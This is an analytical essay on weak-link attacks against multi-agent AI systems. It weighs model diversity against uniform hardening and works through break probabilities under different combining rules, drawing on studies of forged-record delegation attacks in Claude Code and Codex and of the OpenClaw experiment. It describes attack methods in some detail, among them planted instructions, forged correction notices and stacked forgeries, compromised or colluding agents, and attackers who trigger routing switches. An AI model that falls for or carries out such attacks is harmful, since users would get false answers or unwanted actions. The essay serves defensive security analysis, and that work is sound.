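# Diversity versus uniform strength as defences against weak-link attacks in multi-agent AI systems

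## What a weak-link attack is, and the two ways to defend against it

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work together on a task. Each agent is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and often tools that let it, for example, search files, run code or send messages. Companies build these systems because large jobs can be split into parts, and cheaper models can often do the simpler parts. Splitting the work also gives an attacker a choice of targets. A weak-link attack compromises the whole system by compromising its most vulnerable agent.

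Defenders can use two broad strategies, uniform strength and diversity. Uniform strength means bringing every agent up to at least a common level of safety, so that none is much easier to attack than the rest. Diversity means keeping the agents different, so that an attack that works on one does not work on all. Each strategy makes sense on its own, but steps toward one can undo the other.

### How agents work together

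*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, Gradient Institute, 2025) describes a common hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which an orchestrator breaks the task into parts, delegates each part to a specialised sub-agent and combines the results. Each sub-agent generally sees only its own part. A swarm has no central control. Its members exchange messages until they settle on an answer, as a panel of models might when discussing why a factory line has stopped.

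A panel can also vote without discussion, with each member answering alone and a count of the answers deciding the result. A router reads each request and sends it to one of several models, so the user sees only that model's answer. A model pool is the set of models available to one system or used across a whole market of systems. The combining rule turns the agents' outputs into one answer or action. It may let any one agent decide, or require a majority or all of them to agree, and this largely determines how much harm a single bad agent can do.

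Coding assistants are an everyday example. Anthropic's Claude Code can hand a search through many files to a sub-agent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the sub-agent works in its own context (the text a model has in front of it) and returns only a summary, which keeps search results out of the main conversation. Users can route the work to a cheaper model such as Haiku. Earlier versions always ran the built-in file searcher on Haiku, but by July 2026 it ran by default on the main conversation's model, up to a cap. Because of that cap, the search still runs on Opus for many customers whose main conversation uses the higher-tier Fable model. Codex, OpenAI's rival product, works similarly, although as of May 2026 it started sub-agents only when a user asked for them, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. One of OpenAI's sample configurations gives a read-only "explorer" its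 own model and has it gather evidence before other agents review the code.

Suppose a developer asks such an assistant who approved a change, and the answer is in one of a few hundred issue-tracker files. An outsider has added a false record. The sub-agent finds it and reports the wrong name, and the orchestrator, which never opened the file, repeats that name to the developer. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, staged attacks of this kind against Claude Code and Codex, using fictional records. With several kinds of forgery, a strong model almost never made mistakes when it read the files itself, but made them far more often when a weaker model did the reading. The attacker needed only the ability to write a file where an agent would look.

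### Three kinds of attacker

The forger in that example never touches the system and only writes something that an agent will later read. When the planted text contains instructions, security researchers call the attack prompt injection. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, separates the direct form, in which the attacker attaches an instruction to the user's own request, from the indirect form, in which the instruction sits in a document, web page or tool output. A forged record contains no instruction, only a false statement presented as a genuine document. An agent that has learned to ignore planted instructions may still believe a false statement. In every test that Wang and Mannby ran with an explicit instruction to automated readers, the models resisted it, while some of the forged records got through.

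A more powerful attacker controls a member of the system outright. Kavathekar and colleagues model this by adding malicious text to an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that define its role, and leaving the benign agents' prompts unchanged. Their "Byzantine" agent, a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way, returns wrong or nonsensical output. Colluding agents work together toward the attacker's goal, and contradicting agents with similar jobs supply conflicting information until the task stalls. Kavathekar and colleagues assume the attacker knows each agent's role and tools but nothing about the models' internals, and they judge even this limited knowledge enough to target weak links. If the attacker can replace a member altogether, that member's former strength no longer helps, and the defence depends on whether the other agents believe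 what it sends them.

The remaining attacker looks for one input that works on many models. This depends on transfer, meaning that an attack built against one model also succeeds against another. The attacker can then develop the attack once and reuse it against every agent in a system, or against systems that belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues warn that where agents run on the same or similar models, "a single adversarial prompt" can make all of them fail together, and that their agreement then makes the bad output look reliable. In their hypothetical example, five fraud-detection agents fine-tuned (trained further) from one base model all miss the same new scheme because the base model misreads a certain linguistic pattern. The system reports high confidence because all five agree.

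Any of these attackers may also know which defence is in place and design the attack around it. This is called an adaptive attack, and a defence that works only against attackers who don't know about it is unreliable.

### What each defence asks of the agents

Researchers commonly measure an agent's weakness by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that make it fail. Uniform strength then means that every agent's rate stays under a set ceiling, such as 5 percent. The ceiling has to apply to each agent because an average can be low even when one agent is very weak. If nine agents have a rate of 1 percent and a tenth has a rate of 60 percent, the average is 6.9 percent, yet most attacks on the tenth agent succeed.

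Diversity concerns whether the agents fail on the same inputs, which a ceiling does not determine. A shared weakness is a flaw that lets one attack succeed against several agents. Agents' failures are correlated when they fail on the same inputs more often than they would if they failed independently. A monoculture is a population of agents so alike that one flaw affects most of them.

A second agent adds more protection the less its failures overlap with the first's. Suppose one agent reads documents, another checks the reader's conclusions against the same documents, and each, tested alone, falls for 10 out of the same set of 100 attacks. If their failures are independent, about one of the 100 attacks fools both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If both fall for the same ten, the checker catches none of the reader's mistakes. If the two sets of ten do not overlap, it catches all of them. Each agent's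 attack success rate is 10% in all three cases, so testing the agents separately cannot distinguish between them.

### The levels at which agents can differ

The shallowest form of diversity is to run two copies of one model with different random seeds, the numbers that initialize the random draws a language model uses to pick its words. The copies' answers vary in wording and sometimes in substance, so an attack that works only some of the time may succeed against one copy and fail against the other. But any flaw in the model is present in both. Different prompts or personas add a little more diversity. A developer can tell one copy to act as a suspicious auditor and another as a helpful planner, which changes what each produces but leaves the underlying network the same.

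A more substantial change is to give agents different base models, the trained networks they run on. One agent might use a Llama model from Meta and another a Gemini model from Google. Product names are an unreliable guide to whether the base models differ, because two products with different names may be fine-tuned versions of the same one.

A base model's training lineage is the data, methods and parent models it comes from. Two companies may train on the same web archive and apply similar rounds of human feedback, or one may train its model on the outputs of the other's (distillation). Nearly all large language models also use some version of the same architecture, or network design, called the transformer. Reid and colleagues list overlapping data, similar optimisation and similar architecture as reasons why different base models can still share biases. They consider the risk highest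 when every agent runs on the same base model, which they call the status quo because keeping agents different takes resources and means giving up the convenience of a standard.

These differences protect a system only if an input that makes one agent fail doesn't make another fail too. A difference in maker or persona is at most a hint that this will happen, particularly as separately built models can converge on the same weaknesses. Differences in output are also an unreliable sign. Reid and colleagues note that agents may express the same idea in different words, which makes a similarity score overstate their diversity, and that similar wording can hide real differences in approach. The direct test for security is to run the same attacks on each agent and compare which ones succeed.

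### Where the argument comes from

Both defences are older than language models. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote in *Of Reasoning* that the evidence for the last conclusion in a chain of reasoning "can be no greater than that of the weakest link". The cryptographer Schneier applied the image to computer security, writing that "Security is a chain", after finding that real systems failed through their hardware, software, networks and people far more than through their mathematics. In *Stronger than the weakest link*, Bradner (1999) described the maxim as a long-standing guide to network security that a US National Research Council report had begun to question.

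Hoepman points out in *The Weakest Link Fallacy* that engineers do not build a well-designed system as a chain. A burglar who breaks the worst lock in a house still has to deal with the alarm. A system is only as strong as its weakest link when one failure is enough to defeat it, and that depends on how its parts combine.

The best-known case for diversity is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), in which seven security specialists criticised the dominance of Microsoft Windows. The report cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The specialists argued that worms such as Nimda and Slammer had spread so fast because the next computer they reached was very likely to be running Windows too. A trade association that had criticised Microsoft during the US antitrust case published the report, but it stated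 that the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

Their central distinction was between redundancy and diversity. Spare machines, like a backup generator, protect against random faults, but they "cannot help if an attack can reach them all" when they share a flaw. The specialists recommended diversity against failures that cascade from one machine to the next, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the installed computers in a critical industry or in government. For unique and indispensable targets, such as air traffic control or a military computer, they recommended concentrating protection around the target, which is a defence by strength.

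Geer returned to the question more even-handedly in *The Evolution of Security* (ACM Queue, 2007). He wrote that computers that are all alike are easier to manage, perhaps easy enough to manage well, but that their protection then has to be flawless. He cited simulations in which the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40 percent of computers were alike. He also cited an experiment in which genetically varied honeybee colonies, whose queens had mated with many males, caught infections as often as uniform colonies but lost a smaller share of their workers. That clearly benefits a beehive, but it would not help a system in which one infected member is enough to do the damage, because variety did not keep infection out.

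### How the two defences conflict

Schneier, one of the 2003 specialists, later set out the opposing case in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He still held that monocultures are dangerous, but he thought the earlier analysis had understated the drawbacks of diversity and overstated how much of it anyone could get. He argued that two operating systems are little better than one, whereas the protective variety in nature runs to hundreds of strains. One system that experts have locked down is also safer than two run by administrators who know neither well. And since a network's security is mainly that of its weakest component, adding a different component adds a new place to break in. He also observed that computers running the same software are less alike than they look. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims, partly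 because firewalls, patches and settings varied.

Two years earlier, the US Air Force had faced this choice as it moved its desktop computers to a single standard configuration. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2008) reported on a workshop about the plan in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, and sorted the threats into three types. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up, and a carefully built standard set-up removes many of them. Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software, which a standard set-up copies onto every machine. Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and spread to others that trust it, and here diversity helps the attacker, who can pick the machine whose flaw is easiest to exploit. The report advised the Air Force to go ahead with the standard set-up, vary the underlying software automatically, and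 reduce the trust between machines. It had no data on how common each type of attack was.

The trust attack applies most directly to AI agents, since an orchestrator that accepts a sub-agent's summary without checking the source is trusting it in this way. The rest of the dilemma applies too. A developer who wants uniform strength will naturally run every agent on the safest available model or give them all the same safety training. That removes the weak member, but the agents are likely to share any flaws that remain. A developer who wants diversity adds other models, each with its own flaws. Unless they are all as strong as the best one, the system's weakest member is now weaker than before.

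The conflict remains even when every agent is equally strong. In the earlier example, the reader and the checker each fell for 10 attacks out of 100. If they fall for the same 10, each of those attacks fools both. If they fall for entirely different ones, no attack fools both, but 20 attacks, rather than 10, fool at least one of them.

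## How the rule for combining agents decides whether one weak agent is enough

If two agents face the same 100 attacks, and each falls for 10 but never for the same one, then 20 attacks fool exactly one agent. A system that acts whenever either agent proposes an action fails on all 20, while a system that uses the same agents but requires both to agree fails on none.

A system's break probability is the probability that an attack makes the whole system fail. It depends on how often each agent fails, how much the failures overlap, and the combining rule. The simplest case assumes that the agents fail independently, meaning that one agent's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails.

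### Break probability under four rules

In some systems any one agent can trigger the action, as when an orchestrator carries out whatever any sub-agent recommends. The attacker then loses only when every agent resists. If pᵢ is the share of attacks of some fixed kind that make agent i fail, and the agents fail independently, they all resist with probability ∏(1 − pᵢ), the product over all agents. The break probability is therefore 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). When the rates are small, this is close to their sum. For example, seven agents at 1 percent each give a break probability of 6.8 percent.

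If all the agents must agree, the attack has to make every one of them fail, and the break probability is ∏pᵢ if they fail independently. The same applies to stacked safeguards. In its September 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes two layers in Claude Code. One inspects incoming text for planted instructions and the other blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. Multiplying their miss rates would be correct only if the layers missed attacks independently. They examine different things, which makes independence more plausible but doesn't establish it.

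For a majority of three, at least two agents must fail. Adding up the three pairs gives p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃, but this triple-counts the case where all three fail, so the break probability is that sum minus 2p₁p₂p₃. With equal rates it becomes 3p² − 2p³, or 0.104 when p is 0.2. Larger groups need the same calculation over every set of agents that makes up a majority. The formula also assumes that the failing agents all propose the same thing. Unrelated mistakes rarely lead two models to propose the same wrong command, but a planted instruction can specify the command, so every agent it fools proposes the same one.

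If a router sends a share wᵢ of requests to agent i regardless of what the attacker does, the break probability is the weighted average Σwᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that an attack breaks agent i. An attacker who can influence the routing can raise the break probability as high as max pᵢ, that of the weakest agent.

Fable 5.1, for example, switches to the older Claude Opus 4.8 when a classifier detects certain cybersecurity or biology content, and an attacker could in principle trigger the switch on purpose. According to Anthropic, the switch happened in 23 percent of runs on a prompt-injection benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. These successes are too few to rank the two models, but an attacker who could choose between them would have gained little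 on this benchmark.

Under the "any one" rule, every attack that fools the weakest agent succeeds, so the system can't be safer than that agent, and one weak agent is enough to compromise it. Under the "all" rule, every attack that the strongest agent resists fails, so the system is at least as safe as that agent, and one weak agent is never enough. Both limits hold whether or not the agents' failures are independent.

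Majority voting falls between a rule that fails when any one agent fails and a rule that fails only when all of them do, but it becomes much easier to break once an attacker controls one voter. Suppose three voters each fail independently 20 percent of the time and the attacker takes one over. The attacker then needs only one of the other two to fail, and the probability that the majority fails rises from 0.104 to 0.36. With five voters, it rises from 0.058 to 0.18.

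### Unequal agents with the same average

Two agents with failure rates of 0.1 and 0.3 have the same average failure rate as two agents that each fail at a rate of 0.2, so comparing the pairs shows the effect of making the agents equally reliable without changing the average.

| Rule | Rates 0.1 and 0.3 | Rates 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent can act | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Both must agree | 0.03 | 0.04 |
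| Router, half the requests each | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attacker chooses the agent | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Equal strength is slightly better under "any one", slightly worse under "all", and much better against an attacker who can choose which agent to target. Suppose attacks succeed against the two agents at rates m + d and m − d. The overall probability of success is then 1 − (1 − m)² + d² under "any one" and m² − d² under "all", so unequal strength changes it by only d². An attacker who can choose targets the weaker agent and gains d. If d is 0.1, that gain is 0.1, compared with a change of 0.01 under either rule. For agents of moderately different strength, the main reason to make them equally strong is to protect against targeted attacks.

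The pattern holds for any number of independent agents, by a theorem Wassily Hoeffding published in 1956. According to *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009), the number of successes in a set of independent trials with a fixed average probability "is most spread out" when all the probabilities are equal. A "success" here is an agent failing, so equal agents maximise both the probability that none fail and the probability that all fail. For a given average failure probability, a system of equal agents is therefore least likely to break under the "any one" rule and most likely to break under the "all" rule.

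Majority voting behaves like "all" when the agents are reasonably strong. A majority vote among three agents with failure rates of 0.2 fails with probability 0.104, compared with 0.098 for agents with rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. *More, better or different?* (2024) similarly reports that, of two juries with the same size and average competence, the uneven one is more likely to reach the right verdict. According to the paper, this is because the better-than-average members have more influence on the verdict than the worse-than-average ones. The result holds only if the average is good enough, and for three agents an average failure rate of one third or less guarantees it.

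Hardening a weak agent still helps. If a developer lowers the 0.3 agent to 0.1 and leaves the other alone, the average falls, and so does the break probability under every rule in the table. It drops from 0.37 to 0.19 under "any one" and from 0.03 to 0.01 under "all". The comparison at a fixed average matters when strengthening one agent means neglecting another.

In that case, which agent is better to improve depends on the rule. If the rates start again at 0.1 and 0.3 and one of them falls by 0.05, then under "any one" improving the weaker agent gives 0.325 and improving the stronger one gives 0.335. Under "all", the same changes give 0.025 and 0.015, so improving the stronger agent helps more.

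### When agents fail on the same attacks

Real agents rarely fail independently. Suppose an attack fools two agents with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and fools both with probability q. Under the "all" rule, where the attack must fool both, it succeeds with probability q. Under the "any one" rule, where fooling either is enough, it succeeds with probability p₁ + p₂ − q, because adding p₁ and p₂ counts the shared failures twice. These probabilities always sum to p₁ + p₂, so for fixed p₁ and p₂, more overlap makes the system safer under the "any one" rule and less safe by the same amount under the "all" rule.

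If both agents have a failure rate of 0.2 and fail independently, the probability q that they fail together is 0.04. If they never fail together, q is 0, so the break probability is 0.40 under "any one" and zero under "all". If they always fail together, it is 0.20 under both rules. A correlation of 0.5 between the failures gives 0.28 under "any one" and 0.12 under "all". Diversity, in the sense of agents failing on different inputs, therefore lowers the break probability under "all" but raises it under "any one".

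Repeated attacks on a single model illustrate the "any one" rule, because the attacker needs only one success. Schneier reported in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that one attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, and that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0 percent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the 15-attempt rate would have been about 38 percent.

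Gray Swan's coding tests, which Anthropic reports, show the same clustering. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, without the added probes for planted instructions, 2.68 percent of attempts succeeded. If those successes had been spread evenly and independently, the attacker would have broken nearly all 40 scenarios, but it broke 27 because some were much harder than others. Attempts on one model are not equivalent to separate agents, but the same arithmetic applies. When successes cluster, more tries add less than the independent formula predicts.

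For a majority, overlap usually does harm. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) modelled a committee in which each member's judgement combines a shared component with an individual one. They proved that correlation raises the break probability under "all" and lowers it under "any one". For majorities whose members are right more often than not, they proved that a small amount of correlation increases the error, and they found no exception when they checked a grid of larger values numerically. At perfect correlation, each of these rules gives the same result as a single agent.

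The model also limits how far adding voters can reduce error. If each member is right with probability p and the shared component has weight ρ, the majority's error rate approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ) as the number of voters grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members that are wrong 20 percent of the time and a ρ of 0.6, that limit is about 14 percent.

The value 0.6 matches an estimate by Li and Hai, who collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four yes-or-no tasks (checking facts, checking mathematical solutions, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions). The estimated ρ averaged about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. Between repeated samples from one model, the median was 1.00, and a vote among three samples hardly reduced errors. Here ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores behind the votes, which is higher than the correlation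 between the votes themselves. The study measured ordinary mistakes, not attacks, so it gives only a rough idea of how attack failures overlap.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a more extreme case in stock-trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the three models' errors had been independent, their majority vote should have been right 64.9 percent of the time. It was right 59.9 percent of the time, about what the formula implies for a single model. The correlation between their errors was 0.96.

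When a developer chooses a second agent, how much its failures overlap with the first agent's can matter more than its strength. If a strong agent fails on 10 percent of attacks and the rule requires both agents to agree, adding an exact copy that always fails with it leaves the break probability at 0.10. Adding a much weaker agent that fails on 30 percent of attacks, independently of the first, lowers it to 0.03. If the two agents' failures overlap as in Li and Hai's model with ρ = 0.6, the break probability is about 0.07, which is still lower than with the copy.

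Under the "any one" rule, adding the same weaker model makes the system easier to break. Adding a copy leaves the break probability at 0.10, while adding the different model raises it to 0.37 if the failures are independent, or to about 0.33 with the overlap. The combining rule therefore determines whether diversity or uniform strength is the better defence in this example.

### The OpenClaw experiment

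In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) compared two of these rules on software that can do real damage. OpenClaw runs on users' own machines and turns the output of language models into shell commands, file operations and other actions. Several agents can propose actions, and a controller decides which to execute. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick. The attacks were fixed in advance and included planted instructions and attempts to confuse an agent about its role or push it into using a tool.

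The three models were about equally vulnerable. Under attack, GPT-5.2 failed 37 percent of the time, Llama-4-Maverick 35 percent and DeepSeek-R1 31 percent. With defences such as policy checks and filters on execution, the rates fell to 28, 22 and 19 percent. The defences only slightly impaired normal use, lowering the share of legitimate tasks that the system completed from 93 to 89 percent and raising the median delay from 420 to 468 milliseconds.

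If failures are independent and there is one agent on each model, those rates give a break probability under the "any one" rule of 0.72 without the defences and 0.55 with them. Under a majority rule, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.13. Switching from "any one" to a majority would therefore reduce the break probability more than adding the defences would.

Jamshidi and colleagues reported break probabilities for one, three, five and seven agents, with 800 trials per configuration. Under the "any one" rule, the probability rose from 0.24 for a single agent to 0.86 for seven. When they required at least half of the agents to propose the same action, it rose only to 0.48. The table compares these results with the prediction for agents that fail independently, each 24 percent of the time. The last column gives the lowest average failure rate per agent that could produce both reported figures.

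| Agents | Any one, reported | Any one, predicted | Majority, reported | Majority, predicted | Lowest possible average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The "any one" results almost perfectly match what independent failures would produce. Under majority voting, the reported break probability doubles as voters are added, although it should fall if voters fail independently and each fails less than half the time.

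Correlation between agents can't explain why the majority reportedly breaks in 48 percent of trials if the agents really fail 24 percent of the time. Seven such agents produce 7 × 0.24 = 1.68 failures per trial on average. The majority breaks only when at least four agents fail, so it can break in at most 1.68 / 4 = 42 percent of trials.

The last column comes from a similar count. With seven agents, at least one fails in 86 percent of trials and at least four fail in 48 percent. Each trial in the larger group contributes at least one failure, and each trial in the smaller group contributes at least three more. The average is therefore at least 0.86 + 3 × 0.48 = 2.30 failures per trial, or 0.33 per agent. This holds however the failures are correlated, provided that both rows describe the same agents under the same attacks. Jamshidi and colleagues state that they changed only the rule.

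The multi-agent average of 0.33 is close to the three models' average of 0.34 without defences. The single-agent figure of 0.24 is closer to their average of 0.23 with defences. So the multi-agent systems may have run without the defences and the single agent with them, although the paper doesn't describe the experiment that way.

At a failure rate of 0.34, positive correlation between failures explains the direction of both seven-agent results, but not their sizes as easily. Independent failures would give 0.95 under "any one" and 0.19 under majority, and correlation lowers the first and raises the second, toward the reported 0.86 and 0.48. *Unanimously Bullish* uses a correlation model in which a shared cause makes some attacks harder for every agent. In that model, a correlation of about 0.36 reproduces the three-agent figures well, giving 0.57 under "any one" and 0.32 under majority,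 against a reported 0.33. But if the correlation is set to match "any one" at five and seven agents, the model gives majority figures of only 0.29 and 0.26, against a reported 0.41 and 0.48. To reach 0.48, nearly every trial would need to have exactly zero, one or four failing agents, which would be an odd pattern.

A simpler explanation is that the "any one" figures came from a formula, although Jamshidi and colleagues label them "observed" and give a confidence interval for the seven-agent result. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ appears just before the figures, and a single-agent rate of 0.244, which rounds to 0.24, reproduces every entry exactly. Seven agents on three models must also include some that share a model. Their failures would probably overlap, which would have pulled the results below the formula's predictions. The method runs each agent separately and combines the results afterwards,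 so the figures could have been calculated at that step. Jamshidi and colleagues also list as a limitation that their analysis covers only the permissive rule, and they leave a systematic study of consensus thresholds to future work, which adds to the doubt.

This is an inference from the published numbers, and the replication package could confirm or refute it. Until someone checks, the experiment is decent evidence that a system of this kind is much harder to break when its agents must agree than when any one of them can act alone. It doesn't reliably show how fast the risk grows with each added agent, and the rising figures in the majority row are weak grounds for concluding that more voters make a vote less safe.

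The experiment also can't show how diversity affects risk, because it varied the rule and the number of agents but not how different the agents were. Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that using different models increases risk under the "any one" rule and reduces it when agreement is required. The formulas support that conclusion for agents of equal strength. A proper test of diversity would compare seven copies of one model with a mixed group that has the same average failure rate.

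These rates are high by the standards of late 2026. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic reports that a single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 percent for 15 attempts. The tests differ too much to compare with OpenClaw's directly, but the gap between models shows how much risk one weak agent can add. If each agent fails at its 15-attempt rate, independently of the others, seven agents at 1.0 percent would break 6.8 percent of the time under "any one". Swapping one of them for an agent at 9.2 percent would raise that to 14.5 percent, with the weak agent adding more risk than the other six together.

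### What a strict rule costs

Requiring every agent to agree also gives every agent a veto. If three agents each wrongly refuse 5 percent of legitimate actions, and do so independently, the system blocks about 14 percent of them. One weak agent is therefore enough for an attacker who wants to block legitimate actions, even though an attacker who wants to force an action through would need every agent to approve it.

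The economists Sah and Stiglitz worked out the general trade-off for human organisations, and Li and Hai later applied it to AI committees. A committee of n members approves an action when at least k of them vote for it. The best k increases with the odds that a proposal is bad, multiplied by how many times worse it is to approve a bad proposal than to reject a good one. A system that can delete a company's files should therefore require more agreement than one that suggests ideas for a person to sort through.

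Li and Hai estimated each model's error rates on half of the items and measured the cost of the committees' mistakes on the other half. Simple majority scored 60.25 on their cost scale. Choosing the best k while assuming that the models' errors were independent lowered the score to 52.50, and allowing for the measured correlations lowered it to 50.77. In their data, choosing k this way therefore mattered more than modelling the correlation, though correlation still changed the choice of k in about 41 percent of cases.

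Correlated errors can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a divided one. Li and Hai show that this can happen when members' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. A good proposal will usually lose a few votes to members' separate mistakes, but a flaw that all the members share can lead them to approve a bad one unanimously.

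## How one weak agent's error passes through a stronger one

An orchestrator that delegates reading to a sub-agent and sees only its summary may miss a false record, because the summary may leave out the details that would have exposed the forgery. The record still has to get past both agents to reach the user, which resembles the "all" rule, under which a system is at least as safe as its strongest agent. But that rule protects a system only if each agent sees the attack directly.

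### From the forged file to the final answer

Wang and Mannby built their experiments around this path. They wrote 180 short fictional passages, each with a question that has two possible answers. Each passage establishes a fact, such as who designed a treaty. A model can't answer from memory because the facts are fictional, and it can't pick the only name it sees because both candidates appear in the text. They put the genuine record in a store of files and planted forged files that support the wrong answer. The genuine record stayed in place, so a careful reader could still answer correctly.

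The forgeries come in several types. A correction notice announces an amendment to an earlier record. An annotation, signed by a senior archivist, says that someone misread the record. Repetition uses several later sources that all give the false version. A stacked forgery combines these approaches in five documents, in a store of 35 files. Every forgery is dated before the record it supposedly corrects and lacks the accession line (an archive's registration entry) that every genuine record carries. Only a control version of the correction notice is free of these two tells.

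In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 the sub-agent. The researchers removed Opus's file tools so that it had to delegate. In Codex, GPT-5.6-sol directed the weaker GPT-5.6-terra. Codex has no setting to remove these tools, so the researchers told the orchestrator to delegate and checked each trial to see whether it had. They also wrote a reference harness, a 200-line program that gives models tools and runs them in a loop, to test other pairs. A trial counts as a failure if the agent gets the fact right without the forgery but gives the forger's answer when the forgery is present.

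The table shows failures out of 180 facts unless it gives another total. A dash means that the researchers did not report that test.

| System | Forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker reader alone | Delegated to weaker reader | Delegated to equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code | Correction, no tells | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Claude Code | Annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
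| Claude Code | Stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex | Correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Correction, no tells | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex | Stacked | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex | Repetition | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Reference | Stacked | 27 | – | 149 | – |
| Reference | Repetition | 0 of 540 | – | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

With stacked forgeries in Claude Code, Opus 5 failed once when it read the files itself and 75 times when Haiku read them. In small tests on an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, the orchestrator alone failed in none of 59 trials, while the delegating system failed in 32 of 60. The effect did not appear in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single text search.

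### Whether the weak model or the handover is to blame

Delegation could cause errors without any attack, because summaries lose information. To test this, the researchers repeated the delegation in both products on a store with no forgeries and found no failures in 180 facts. They also replaced the weak sub-agent with a second copy of the orchestrator's model, which brought failures back to about the level of the orchestrator alone.

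The reference harness gives the most detailed comparison, with eight pairs of models facing repetition forgeries. Opus 4.6 failed on 148 facts when it delegated to gpt-oss-20b, 118 with GPT-3.5-turbo, 98 with gpt-4o-mini and 4 with a copy of itself. Sonnet 4.6 failed on 97 facts with gpt-4o-mini and 1 with a copy of itself, while GPT-5.5 failed on 92 with GPT-5-nano and 6 with a copy of itself. Switching the orchestrator from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.6 changed the total by one fact when gpt-4o-mini was the reader, whereas switching among the three weaker readers under Opus 4.6 changed it by up to 50.

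Wang and Mannby say that failures rise steadily as the sub-agent gets weaker. But gpt-oss-20b, the sub-agent that was worst at reading forged records among the five pairs, is more than two years newer than GPT-3.5-turbo and generally more capable. A developer would therefore have to test a model on forged records to learn how weak it is at reading them.

In these tests, a pair of identical strong models was much safer than a mixed pair. Several mixed pairs combined models from different companies, but this gave no visible protection because the second model never examined the evidence that had fooled the first. Diversity can help only if the agents examine the same evidence.

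The controls do not fully rule out other causes. An orchestrator writes the instructions for its sub-agent and typically asks it to summarise the files, whereas a model working alone is asked to choose between two names. The researchers could give both the same instructions only in their reference harness, because neither product allows it.

How often users face this risk depends on their settings. Claude Code's file searcher no longer always runs on Haiku, and Codex sub-agents use the parent's model unless someone configures them otherwise, although Wang and Mannby describe the cheaper sub-agent as each product's default. If a Claude Code user chooses Haiku for a sub-agent, any sub-agents it starts will also run on Haiku unless their own settings name another model. For Codex, OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6-terra for exploration, read-heavy scans and reviews of large files, which is close to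 the job it did in the experiment.

### What the summary leaves out

Claude Code records what a sub-agent sends back, so the researchers could check which details Haiku's summaries kept. When Opus 5 opened the stacked forgery itself, it pointed out the missing provenance (the record of where a document came from) in all 180 trials, but Haiku's summaries mentioned it in only 96.

Losing this warning seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. Opus gave the wrong answer with 21 of the 96 summaries that kept the warning (22 percent) and 54 of the 84 that lost it (64 percent). With annotation forgeries, the summaries kept the warning in only 55 of 180 trials, yet the failure rate was 7 percent with it and 13 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The warnings also weren't randomly assigned, so summaries that included one may have been better in other ways.

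The orchestrator also checked less when it delegated. With stacked forgeries, it averaged 3.2 turns using tools, compared with 6.3 when it read the files itself. Wang and Mannby suggest that the orchestrator can still verify when it delegates but no longer has the occasion to. They label this a hypothesis because they did not run a test that kept the delegation and either forced or forbade one look at the original record.

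A separate simulation removed the orchestrator's access to the source completely. An attacker misled a worker agent, which reported its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that turns other agents' reports into an answer. Five models took turns as aggregator. None gave a wrong answer in 780 trials with honest workers. Under attack, the worker accepted the falsehood in 757 of 780 trials, and the aggregator repeated it in 751 of those.

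When the aggregator received its input from an attacked worker, Opus 5 was wrong 95.3 percent of the time and the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong 96.0 percent of the time. A stronger model therefore helps little in that position. The results are only weak evidence about the aggregators' judgement, because they had no other information to use.

### Losing evidence without an attacker

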